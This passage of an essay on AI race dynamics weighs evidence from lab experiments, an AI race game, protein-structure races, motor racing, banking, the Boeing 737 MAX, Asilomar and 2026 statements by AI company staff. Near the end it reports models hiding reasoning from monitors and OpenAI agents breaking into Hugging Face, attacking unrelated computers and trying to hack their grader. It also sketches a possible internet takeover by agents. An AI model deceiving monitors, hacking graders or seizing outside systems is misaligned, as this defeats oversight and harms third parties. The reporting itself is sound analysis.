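But people do not always choose risk when a contest rewards it. In Petra Nieken's *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (2010), two players first chose how much luck would affect the result and then how hard to work. Theory predicted that both would choose more luck, because effort would then matter less and both could work less. The players did work less when luck mattered more, but they did not learn to choose more luck.

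None of these experiments increased the total reward while keeping its division the same. They suggest that close contests and wide prize gaps can encourage risk-taking, but they don't show whether people would behave differently if they were competing for a trillion dollars instead of 600 kroner.

### Paying more than the prize is worth

Shubik introduced the dollar auction in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). Bidders in this auction may overpay to avoid losing what they have already bid, but the rules alone do not force them to. *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) works out how two rational bidders should behave if each has a fixed amount of money and can bid only in five-cent steps.

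Suppose that each bidder has $2.50. Someone who has already bid $1.55 would rather bid the full $2.50, paying another 95 cents to win for certain, than lose the dollar. A rival who has bid much less should therefore give up once the bid reaches $1.55. By the same reasoning, someone who has bid 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55. So an opening bid of 60 cents should make the rival withdraw, and the first bidder should gain 40 cents. This works only if each bidder knows how much the other can spend and trusts the other to reason this way. Companies that can keep raising money from investors have no such fixed limit.

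People in the laboratory did not follow this logic either. In *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016), 48 people in Bari competed, alone or in teams of two, for a prize of 10 units, worth one euro. Each side faced the same opponent in ten auctions, and every new bid gave the other side 30 seconds to reply. The winner paid more than the prize was worth in 44 of the 160 auctions, and the two sides' combined payments exceeded its value in 77.

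One pair of individuals bid 60 and 59 units in their second auction, paying 119 units between them for a prize of 10. In the next auction they bid 45 and 44. They then kept their bids below 2 for four auctions, but bid 12 and 11 in the eighth. Another pair stopped competing after three auctions, and from then on one player bid 10 and the other bid nothing. Experience helped some players, but it did not reliably stop them from bidding too much again.

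In questionnaires, many players said they had kept bidding to reduce their losses. Each further bid can be reasonable if the other side is about to give up. Players make a mistake when they expect this too often, or when they enter the contest without thinking about how it could end. In the terms of the AI debate, this behavior is partly a race and partly a mistake, and it can happen even when the prize is small.

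Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, ran three experiments with 1,229 people to see what would stop the bidding. Without help, most people, including experienced managers, bid more than 10 euros for 10 euros. People did better after they had lost money in the same auction or one with a similar structure. Practice in an ordinary competitive auction, where the loser pays nothing, did not help. Learning what had happened to other bidders helped, but setting a personal limit beforehand did not. Hafenbrädl and Woike think people who are calm when they set a limit cannot imagine how badly they will want to win later.

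A more famous example, recounted by Hafenbrädl and Woike, is weaker evidence. A class of about 70 executives bid a 20-dollar note up to 2,000 dollars, but the winner did not have to pay in full, and the bidders may have guessed this. People also overpay outside the classroom. Augenblick (2016), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, found average profit margins of more than 50 per cent in 166,000 online auctions where bidders could not recover the cost of their bids.

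### Playing out an AI race

Unlike the participants in these experiments, players of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, can cause a disaster for everyone. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) review 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games involved 8 to 12 people, divided into teams that played the governments of the United States and China and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

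Each turn represents two years. The teams choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and they may keep either secret. A facilitator then decides the outcome. The most advanced kind of AI in the game would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

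When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. As they approached the most advanced AI, they tended to ignore safety until the last moment or ask governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader, often with cyberattacks, to stop it from finishing. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

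In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of an immediate safety concern. The players were aware of the danger. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and groups from AI companies played four of them. Some players paused earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and their games often ended better.

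The game's design made a race likely. It gave teams conditions for victory, and its designers wrote the rules so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster than they then expected it to in reality. The facilitators who judged the players' actions had helped design the game, and they later drew the lessons from it. They had completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied more on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

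The players' backgrounds also shaped the stories. Teams playing China generally took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. But at least 28 of the games took place in Britain or America, so the China teams' behaviour is better evidence of how people there imagine the Chinese government than of what it would do.

The players' refusal to wait is harder to attribute to the rules, because they could always have waited. But they had little reason to. They lost nothing if an imaginary world ended, and if they held back, they would finish the game without finding out what happened. The exercise is therefore more useful for learning how a race might unfold, for instance through theft or a last-minute attack, than for estimating how often real leaders would take the final risk.

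### From players to executives

People in Bari overpaid for one euro, and people online risked losing £2 to win a race that meant nothing outside the experiment. So competitors can behave recklessly even without the prospect of enormous riches. This weakens the argument that haste proves greed, but riches could still matter. A larger reward might attract bolder people or make everyone try harder, and a larger possible loss might make them more careful.

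Executives also have advantages that the players lacked. They can take months to make a decision, while bidders had 30 seconds, and can consult lawyers and safety researchers. They can also talk to their rivals, within the limits of competition law, while the players in the AI race experiment were anonymous. But seniority doesn't guarantee restraint, since the experienced managers in Hafenbrädl and Woike's auctions overbid too.

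In an experiment by Morone and colleagues, two-person teams made an average winning bid of 7.5 units, compared with 10 for individuals, though there were only eight matches of each kind. This offers some support for the idea that a board would restrain a chief executive who wants to win whatever the consequences. But they also cite an experiment with ordinary auctions in which teams of three overpaid more often than individuals did, apparently because competition between teams was fiercer. A board whose members all want the company to win might therefore make matters worse.

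The people who run AI companies are not a random sample, because they chose to enter the contest and most have won earlier ones. *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) cites research showing that overconfidence affects the decisions of chief executives and chief financial officers. An executive who overestimates the chance of winning, or of keeping a dangerous system under control, could take risks that a typical student would refuse. The AI race experiment found no link between attitudes to risk and unsafe play, but it measured those attitudes with a single choice among gambles worth at most £1.40.

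Executives get practice from the many product launches that come before any decision that could end in catastrophe. But Hafenbrädl and Woike's results suggest that practice helps only if it resembles the trap people will later face, and losing some market share on a launch teaches executives little about a disaster that destroys all the competitors. Nobody could learn from experiencing such a disaster and then try again. In the auctions, though, people did learn from others' losses, so executives might benefit more from studying accidents in other industries than from promising themselves in advance that they will know when to stop.

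## Evidence from other competitions for large rewards

Most players in these experiments could win only a few pounds. Scientists, racing drivers and bankers compete with their careers and sometimes their lives at stake, and records of their work can show how careful they were. Some of the best measurements come from structural biology, where researchers compete to be the first to work out a protein's shape.

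### Racing to publish

A structural biologist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and a more patiently fitted model give a more accurate structure, but both take time, and a team that takes it may come second. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects are nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21 per cent fewer citations, though they still get most of the credit that winners do.

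In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined whether such competition makes the science worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on the same technical measures. The table covers 16,215 newly solved structures from university and industry laboratories and compares projects at the 90th percentile of scientific promise with those at the 10th.

| What Hill and Stein measured | How they measured it | Promising projects compared with unpromising ones |
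|---|---|---|
| Promise | Citations predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein | 63rd percentile of citations, against 31st |
| Competition | Whether a second team had already submitted the same structure when the first team's version came out | About 10% were in a race, against 6% |
| Time | From the X-ray experiment to submission | About two and a half months less, from a base of 1.8 years |
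| Quality | An index of how detailed the X-ray data were, how well the model fitted them and how many implausible angles it contained | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.7 standard deviations would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter. The loss has practical consequences because, by one common standard, about 35 per cent of these structures are not detailed enough for designing drugs.

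Hill and Stein's model suggests that teams rush more valuable projects mainly because those projects attract more competitors. Each team hurries because it is more likely to have a rival. As in Gan's model of AI firms, doubling every reward does not by itself cause haste.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, but when Hill and Stein accounted for a protein's size, which strongly predicts difficulty, the effect on quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose promising projects, and still found a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations.

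Hill and Stein's best test uses publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, which map many kinds of protein. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with four-fifths for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear coming second. The two groups do about equally good work on unpromising proteins, but the ordinary laboratories do worse on promising ones. If difficulty fully explained the drop in quality on promising proteins, it would be just as steep in both groups. Hill and Stein attribute a loss in quality of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a saving of more than four months, to competition.

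The structural genomics groups' work also gets somewhat worse for more promising proteins. These proteins may be a little harder to work on for reasons other than size, or the groups may feel some competition too. If the second explanation is right, competition accounts for nearly all of the original 0.7.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined that a rival was almost certainly doing the same project expected to finish in 11 months, while those who imagined almost no chance of a rival expected to take 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six precautions. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the small fall in planned checks is consistent with the larger loss of quality in the archive.

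Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 a structure.

Like these scientists, AI developers largely agree on which advances would be most valuable, hide unfinished work from one another, and gain by being first. But a poor protein structure doesn't endanger its makers or their rivals, and someone else can replace it. The study is good evidence that competition can make skilled people cut corners, but it can't show whether they would still do so if a mistake might kill them.

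### Crashes on the racetrack

Racing drivers risk their lives. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 American stock-car races from 1990. The prize gap, measured as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 drivers and those of the rest, ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000. Drivers performed better as the gap widened to its average of about $11,000, but widening it further made almost no difference.

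Becker and Huselid gauged recklessness by counting caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed while officials clear the track. In most races, a wider gap in prize money was associated with fewer caution laps. But once the gap exceeded about 14,000 dollars, each extra 1,000 dollars was associated with four or five more caution laps, an increase of over 10 per cent.

This is weak evidence that very large prizes cause crashes. The increase depends on only three races, the ones with a prize gap above 13,000 dollars. The effect also became much weaker when Becker and Huselid included the season's richest race, at Daytona, which they had left out as unusual. Nor can the study separate the effect of the prize gap from that of the total prize. The top 20 drivers received between 69 and 82 per cent of the money in every race, so a wider gap mostly meant a larger total prize.

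Pressure from close rivals has a clearer link to crashes. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) used 14 seasons of races in the same sport to model each driver's chance of crashing. Drivers crashed more often when several lower-ranked drivers were close enough to overtake them in the standings, while rivals just above them mattered less. Pressure from below had the strongest effect when the rankings had become stable, perhaps because drivers then knew which rivals threatened their position.

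In the Norwegian experiment, by contrast, the people who were behind took the most risk, because they had no prize to protect. A racing driver in fifth place does have a position worth protecting, and so does an AI company with many customers and several rivals close behind.

The study by Bothner and colleagues does not vary the prize money, but research on Formula One suggests that the stakes and how similar the rivals are both affect risk-taking. Henrich Greve describes a study in which drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status, and when they were near the top of the rankings late in the season. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reports that American football teams also take more risks against their traditional rivals. Some recklessness in a race may therefore come from who the rival is, regardless of the prize.

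A crash in a motor race can hurt other drivers, much as one AI developer's accident could hurt the rest. But when the track is dangerous, race officials can call a caution lap, during which everyone must slow down and nobody may overtake, so drivers can be careful without losing their places. No official can impose a similar slowdown on all AI developers.

### Banks with something to lose

Banking is a case where large profits made competitors more careful. Suppose a bank's owners have invested 10 million dollars. Careful lending would earn them 2 million for certain. Reckless lending has an 80 per cent chance of earning them 10 million and a 20 per cent chance of ruining the bank. If the bank fails, they lose their investment, and deposit insurance repays the customers. Careful lending would therefore leave the owners with 12 million dollars, and reckless lending with 16 million on average.

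Now suppose the bank has a licence to operate in a market that few others may enter. The licence is worth 40 million dollars in future profits, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. Being careful is now worth 52 million and being reckless only 48 million. If new competitors then cut the licence's value to 10 million, being careful is worth 22 million and being reckless 24 million, so the owners again prefer to gamble.

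Economists call the value of such a licence a bank's charter value. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) proposed that American deposit insurance worked well for decades and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s because greater competition had reduced charter values, leading banks to make riskier loans and keep less capital to absorb losses. He tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, according to the 1988 working-paper version. He estimated charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts, and found that banks with lower charter values took more risk.

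It is harder to establish that low charter value causes banks to take risks than to show that the two are correlated. A bank that has already made bad loans will lose market value, so risk could also lower charter value. Later studies have produced mixed results.

Still, Keeley's explanation shows why large profits can discourage recklessness, since a bank that already earns them keeps them only as long as it survives. In an AI race, however, a company gets the largest profits only if it pulls ahead. A company with secure income from its existing models would have more reason to avoid a disaster than a start-up with nothing to lose. But AI companies rarely have that security, because a rival can win their customers with a better model.

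Banks and AI companies also leave outsiders to bear much of the loss when a gamble fails. If governments protected AI companies' profits to make the companies more cautious, customers would probably pay higher prices. The companies might also spend the extra profit on racing faster, unless the protection depended on their safety records.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with engines that would burn about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing was still considering whether to replace its competing 737 with an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines ordered 260 Airbus planes. The airline also said it would buy 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet decided to build. About six weeks later, Boeing's board approved the new version, which became the 737 MAX.

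The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. Engineers later made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but it still relied on only one of the plane's two sensors at a time. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. Such training would have cost airlines money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars a plane if its pilots needed it. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

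In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to stop the system and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a repair there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. In March 2019, MCAS caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash, killing 157 people.

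The official inquiries differed on how much competition contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. In September 2020, the final report by the Democratic majority on the House of Representatives' transportation committee listed it among the main causes, concluding that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and try to keep to its schedule. The report also blamed mistaken assumptions about pilots, Boeing's concealment of important information, and the FAA's practice of letting Boeing employees do much of the safety approval on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of those employees, 39 per cent of respondents had reported undue pressure.

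Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including reliance on a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records. They did not list rivalry with Airbus, but accident investigators concentrate on what went wrong with a particular flight, so they seldom ask why a manufacturer was in a hurry.

Competition clearly influenced Boeing's decision to update an old design, and it gave Boeing a reason to avoid anything that might require new training. It explains the reliance on a single sensor less well, because a safer design was possible without much new equipment. Boeing's eventual repair compared the two sensors that the plane already had. Boeing seems to have underestimated the danger. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, even though one of its test pilots had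 taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. The race and the mistake probably made each other worse, since a company in a hurry has little wish to re-examine a convenient assumption.

The Boeing 737 MAX case resembles AI development in that the manufacturer understood its product much better than the regulator did, and the public faced most of the danger. But the MAX's flaws did not endanger people on Airbus planes. Regulators could also ground every MAX, as they did in the United States for 20 months. Boeing lost many billions of dollars, and the rest of the industry could learn from the failure. None of that would be possible after an AI disaster that ruined everyone.

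### Fortunes left alone

Some technologies that promised enormous gains have advanced slowly or not at all. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The table lists the gains forgone in the three cases AI Impacts has investigated, as estimated in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

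| Technology | Estimated gain forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or cooling the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition led to bans and expensive safety rules |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, for COVID-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | Ethics boards were reluctant to approve them |

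These sums are comparable to what AI companies hope to earn, but they measure benefits to society, much of which would have gone to people other than the developer. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too, so it would gain little by being first. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is better public health, which power companies can't sell.

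The vaccine case is closer to a race, because several drug companies were competing. Even so, Pfizer or Moderna might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, since demand was not changing that quickly. A company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers without permission would also have struggled to get its vaccine approved and might have lost its standing in medicine. Its competitors faced the same rules, so no company had to fear that obeying them would let a less scrupulous rival win.

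AI Impacts also points out that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, and hardly anyone notices a good product that never appears. Officials therefore have a reason to be cautious even when delay costs billions. This caution can restrain a dangerous technology, but it can also block a beneficial one. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the United States essentially destroyed its nuclear power industry with onerous rules, and that it would be tragic to restrain medicine and energy but not AI.

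Early restraint can last because a technology that nobody uses does not improve. Safety rules made American reactors about ten times more expensive to build, so companies built fewer of them and had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The taboo on geoengineering was more fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

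AI is harder to restrain in several respects. Companies can profit from it more easily, the field already employs many people, and a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Partial restraint may also reduce the risk less. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so building half as many roughly halves the waste. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, slowing most developers would not be enough.

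### The pause in gene splicing

AI researchers often look to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, for an example of scientists restraining themselves. In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz gave it up (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

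In July 1974, Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiments. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would have given bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the general pause with more specific precautions. *CRISPR as agent* explains that they defined four levels of physical containment, with stricter levels for riskier experiments.

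Several conditions made this possible. The pause lasted about seven months and left most of biology untouched. The researchers belonged to a fairly small profession and valued the good opinion of the prominent scientists who had asked them to wait. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that private restraint is more likely in small fields, when the risk is easy to see and when governments seem ready to intervene. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helps.

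The scientists did give something up, since Hill and Stein's work shows how much researchers value being first, and someone could have lost an important discovery because of the pause. But most of the money was still in the future. Peter Lobban, another Stanford student, had suggested in 1969 that altered cells could make human hormones, yet nobody was selling such a product in 1974. Biologists therefore lost far less from a seven-month delay than an AI company with paying customers and large debts would.

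Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the pause was still in force. In 1976, Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded Genentech to exploit the techniques. Several groups then raced to clone the insulin gene, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules while doing so. Yi concludes that these commercial races provide little evidence that the rules controlled how people used the technology.

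Scientists agreed to pause before there was much money to be made, but some broke the rules once large profits seemed likely. This suggests that timing matters and supports the view that large rewards weaken restraint, though a single breach does not prove that the rules failed in general.

As with AI, scientists at Asilomar raised the alarm about their own work and feared an accident that could spread beyond the laboratory. The meeting dealt mainly with accidents, not weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a campaigner against biological weapons who could have helped the meeting understand that threat, was absent. A pause among university scientists offers little guidance on what governments would do if they thought a rival was building a weapon.

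### The cases nobody remembers

Historical examples can mislead because people investigate failures but not successes. Suppose that companies launch 100 new products, 90 of them in a hurry, and that a tenth of both the rushed and the unrushed launches fail. Investigators would examine ten failures and find haste in nine of them. A reader of their reports might conclude that haste was the cause, although nine out of ten successful products were also rushed.

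Airbus developed the A320neo in competition with Boeing's 737 MAX without a similar design failure, and the two companies have competed on many other aircraft that turned out to be safe. Rivalry may still have made Boeing's failure more likely, but investigators cannot tell how much more likely from one disaster, because there is no record of how Boeing would have behaved without a competitor.

AI Impacts has the opposite problem, because its researchers looked for technologies that people had resisted. Its cases show that restraint is possible but not how common it is. Its list of possible cases that it has not yet investigated includes airships, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some of these may have failed because they were impractical or unprofitable, in which case they would not be evidence that people resisted temptation. Many other projects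 probably ended without a public record when someone privately decided that the risk was too great.

People also remember restraint selectively. Asilomar became famous, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that writers on AI cite it so often that Katja Grace wrote a 67-page study to check whether the basic story was true. The Center on Long-Term Risk found only six cases of self-governance that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. Six cases are too few to show how often such efforts fail, so readers can treat them as exceptions or as models, depending on what they already expect.

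There could be no historical record of a race that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore weak evidence that racing is safe, and it is not evidence that racing is deadly either. Near misses might be more informative if companies and governments reported them.

Hill and Stein's study largely avoids this problem because the archive contains good and bad structures from scientists with and without rivals. But the archive omits projects that scientists abandoned before submitting anything. A comparable record for AI would have to include models that companies released, delayed or decided not to build.

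## What people inside the AI companies say drives them

Hill and Stein could measure how much competition hurried structural biologists, but mostly had to infer what the biologists were thinking. AI developers have explained their thinking at length, especially in 2026. They know things outsiders do not, such as how their unreleased models behave and what managers say in meetings, and a few have spoken out even though it hurt them.

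Executives may explain their motives in ways meant to win over investors, recruits or regulators. People also misjudge their own motives, so someone with a fortune in company shares may sincerely believe he is working only to cure disease. The most useful statements go against the speaker's interests or describe something the speaker saw.

### "Intense competitive pressure"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories. Fist and Khan, two policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, later counted more than 1,300, from every frontier AI company in the United States (*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and senior people at Google DeepMind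 and Meta.

The signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but do not ask anyone to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this distinction helped the statement win so much support, because people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

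Most employees gave up little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Fist and Khan report that Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Someone who cared only about money could therefore have signed without losing anything. The signatories' explanation is also flattering to them, since it puts the cause of the haste outside their own companies.

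Some signatories added personal comments to *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge would help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The signatures don't show which game the companies are in, because players in either game would sign.

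### The chief scientist's warning

Pachocki went further on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. He writes that they stayed at the office thinking about how to alert people, not about products or test scores. He now believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

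Heads of research rarely tell the public that their company's work should slow down, as Pachocki did. Altman shared the post and called it important, so Pachocki was not defying his employer. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the same day, OpenAI published figures showing how far it had automated its own research. Its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day.

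*An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives this low priority. The company feels more urgency about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors, and about using AI to do alignment research. Pachocki is therefore directing research towards the rapid self-improvement he warns about, in the hope that the same systems will help to make AI safe. Mowshowitz objects that the two goals look very similar in practice, and that competition pushes companies towards self-improvement and away from safer uses such as medical research.

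Pachocki wants shared standards, as one would expect of someone caught in a race. His hope that AI will solve alignment could still be mistaken, and shared standards would not correct that mistake unless they also gave researchers time to discover it.

### A resignation before the shares vested

Two days after Pachocki's post, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, found that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. Other researchers had resigned over safety, but they had worked for years first and presumably left with their shares.

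Coxon gave up money, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it does not make him right about the danger. He also gained attention from his announcement, which drew more than 115 million views.

In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, Coxon tried to explain why people who fear AI keep building it. He said that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. By this account, Anthropic is hurrying because of the race, whereas OpenAI is hurrying largely because its people misjudge the danger.

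Anthropic's employees may also be wrong about their rivals. Coxon told Mills there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. He was more hopeful about cooperation between American companies, and thought recent accidents had made it easier to agree to slow down.

He told Mills that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast a competitor, but he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners eventually. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He stayed nevertheless, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

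People disagree about whether someone who sincerely holds such a belief should resign. Scott Alexander argues against telling careful companies and worried employees to stop regardless of what others do. He thinks the world will be worse off if the race continues with fewer developers who take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resigning with a public warning plainly works. Alexander's argument shows that Hubinger's choice is compatible with real fear. But an employee who stayed for the money could give the same argument, so staying reveals little about a person's motives.

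### Anonymous fears about unreleased models

In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these sources described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

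Axios's sources raised three explanations for the companies' haste. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety. Inc. Russia reports that some also thought their leaders underestimated the danger, and that researchers worried that competition would influence decisions about releases.

Anonymous employees can criticise their managers without risking their jobs, but readers cannot judge who is speaking or what that person has seen. Reports of how a model behaved in tests are stronger evidence than predictions of what executives will do. IBTimes UK notes that Axios's report included no executive's response to the specific fear about profits. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

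### Why Amodei builds AI and wants to slow it down

Amodei has given the fullest public account of why someone who fears AI would build it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with disease. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. For Amodei, then, much of AI's appeal is longer and healthier life, which in Jones's model justified far more risk than extra wealth did.

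His other main reason is rivalry. If developers like Anthropic refused to build AI, he argues, humanity would either miss the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He says commercial incentives can worsen the risks by driving a "race to the bottom", but he describes them as a pressure on the industry rather than one of his own motives. He says Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit".

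Amodei also says that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he did not see what researchers would do with the extra time. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about when a pause would be most useful.

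But governments could also have used the time to develop ways to monitor AI companies and check compliance with an international agreement, tools that the July signatories say the world still lacks. Slowing down would have been easier before the companies had so many customers and investors, as it was for the biologists who paused gene splicing.

Amodei says two things changed his mind. AI began to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking other people's computers.

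He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The second would need government help, because competition law may forbid companies from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains that the third has four possible levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The step Anthropic took alone would make a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself limit Anthropic's speed. A company would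 make that choice whether it feared being overtaken or simply did not want to lose revenue.

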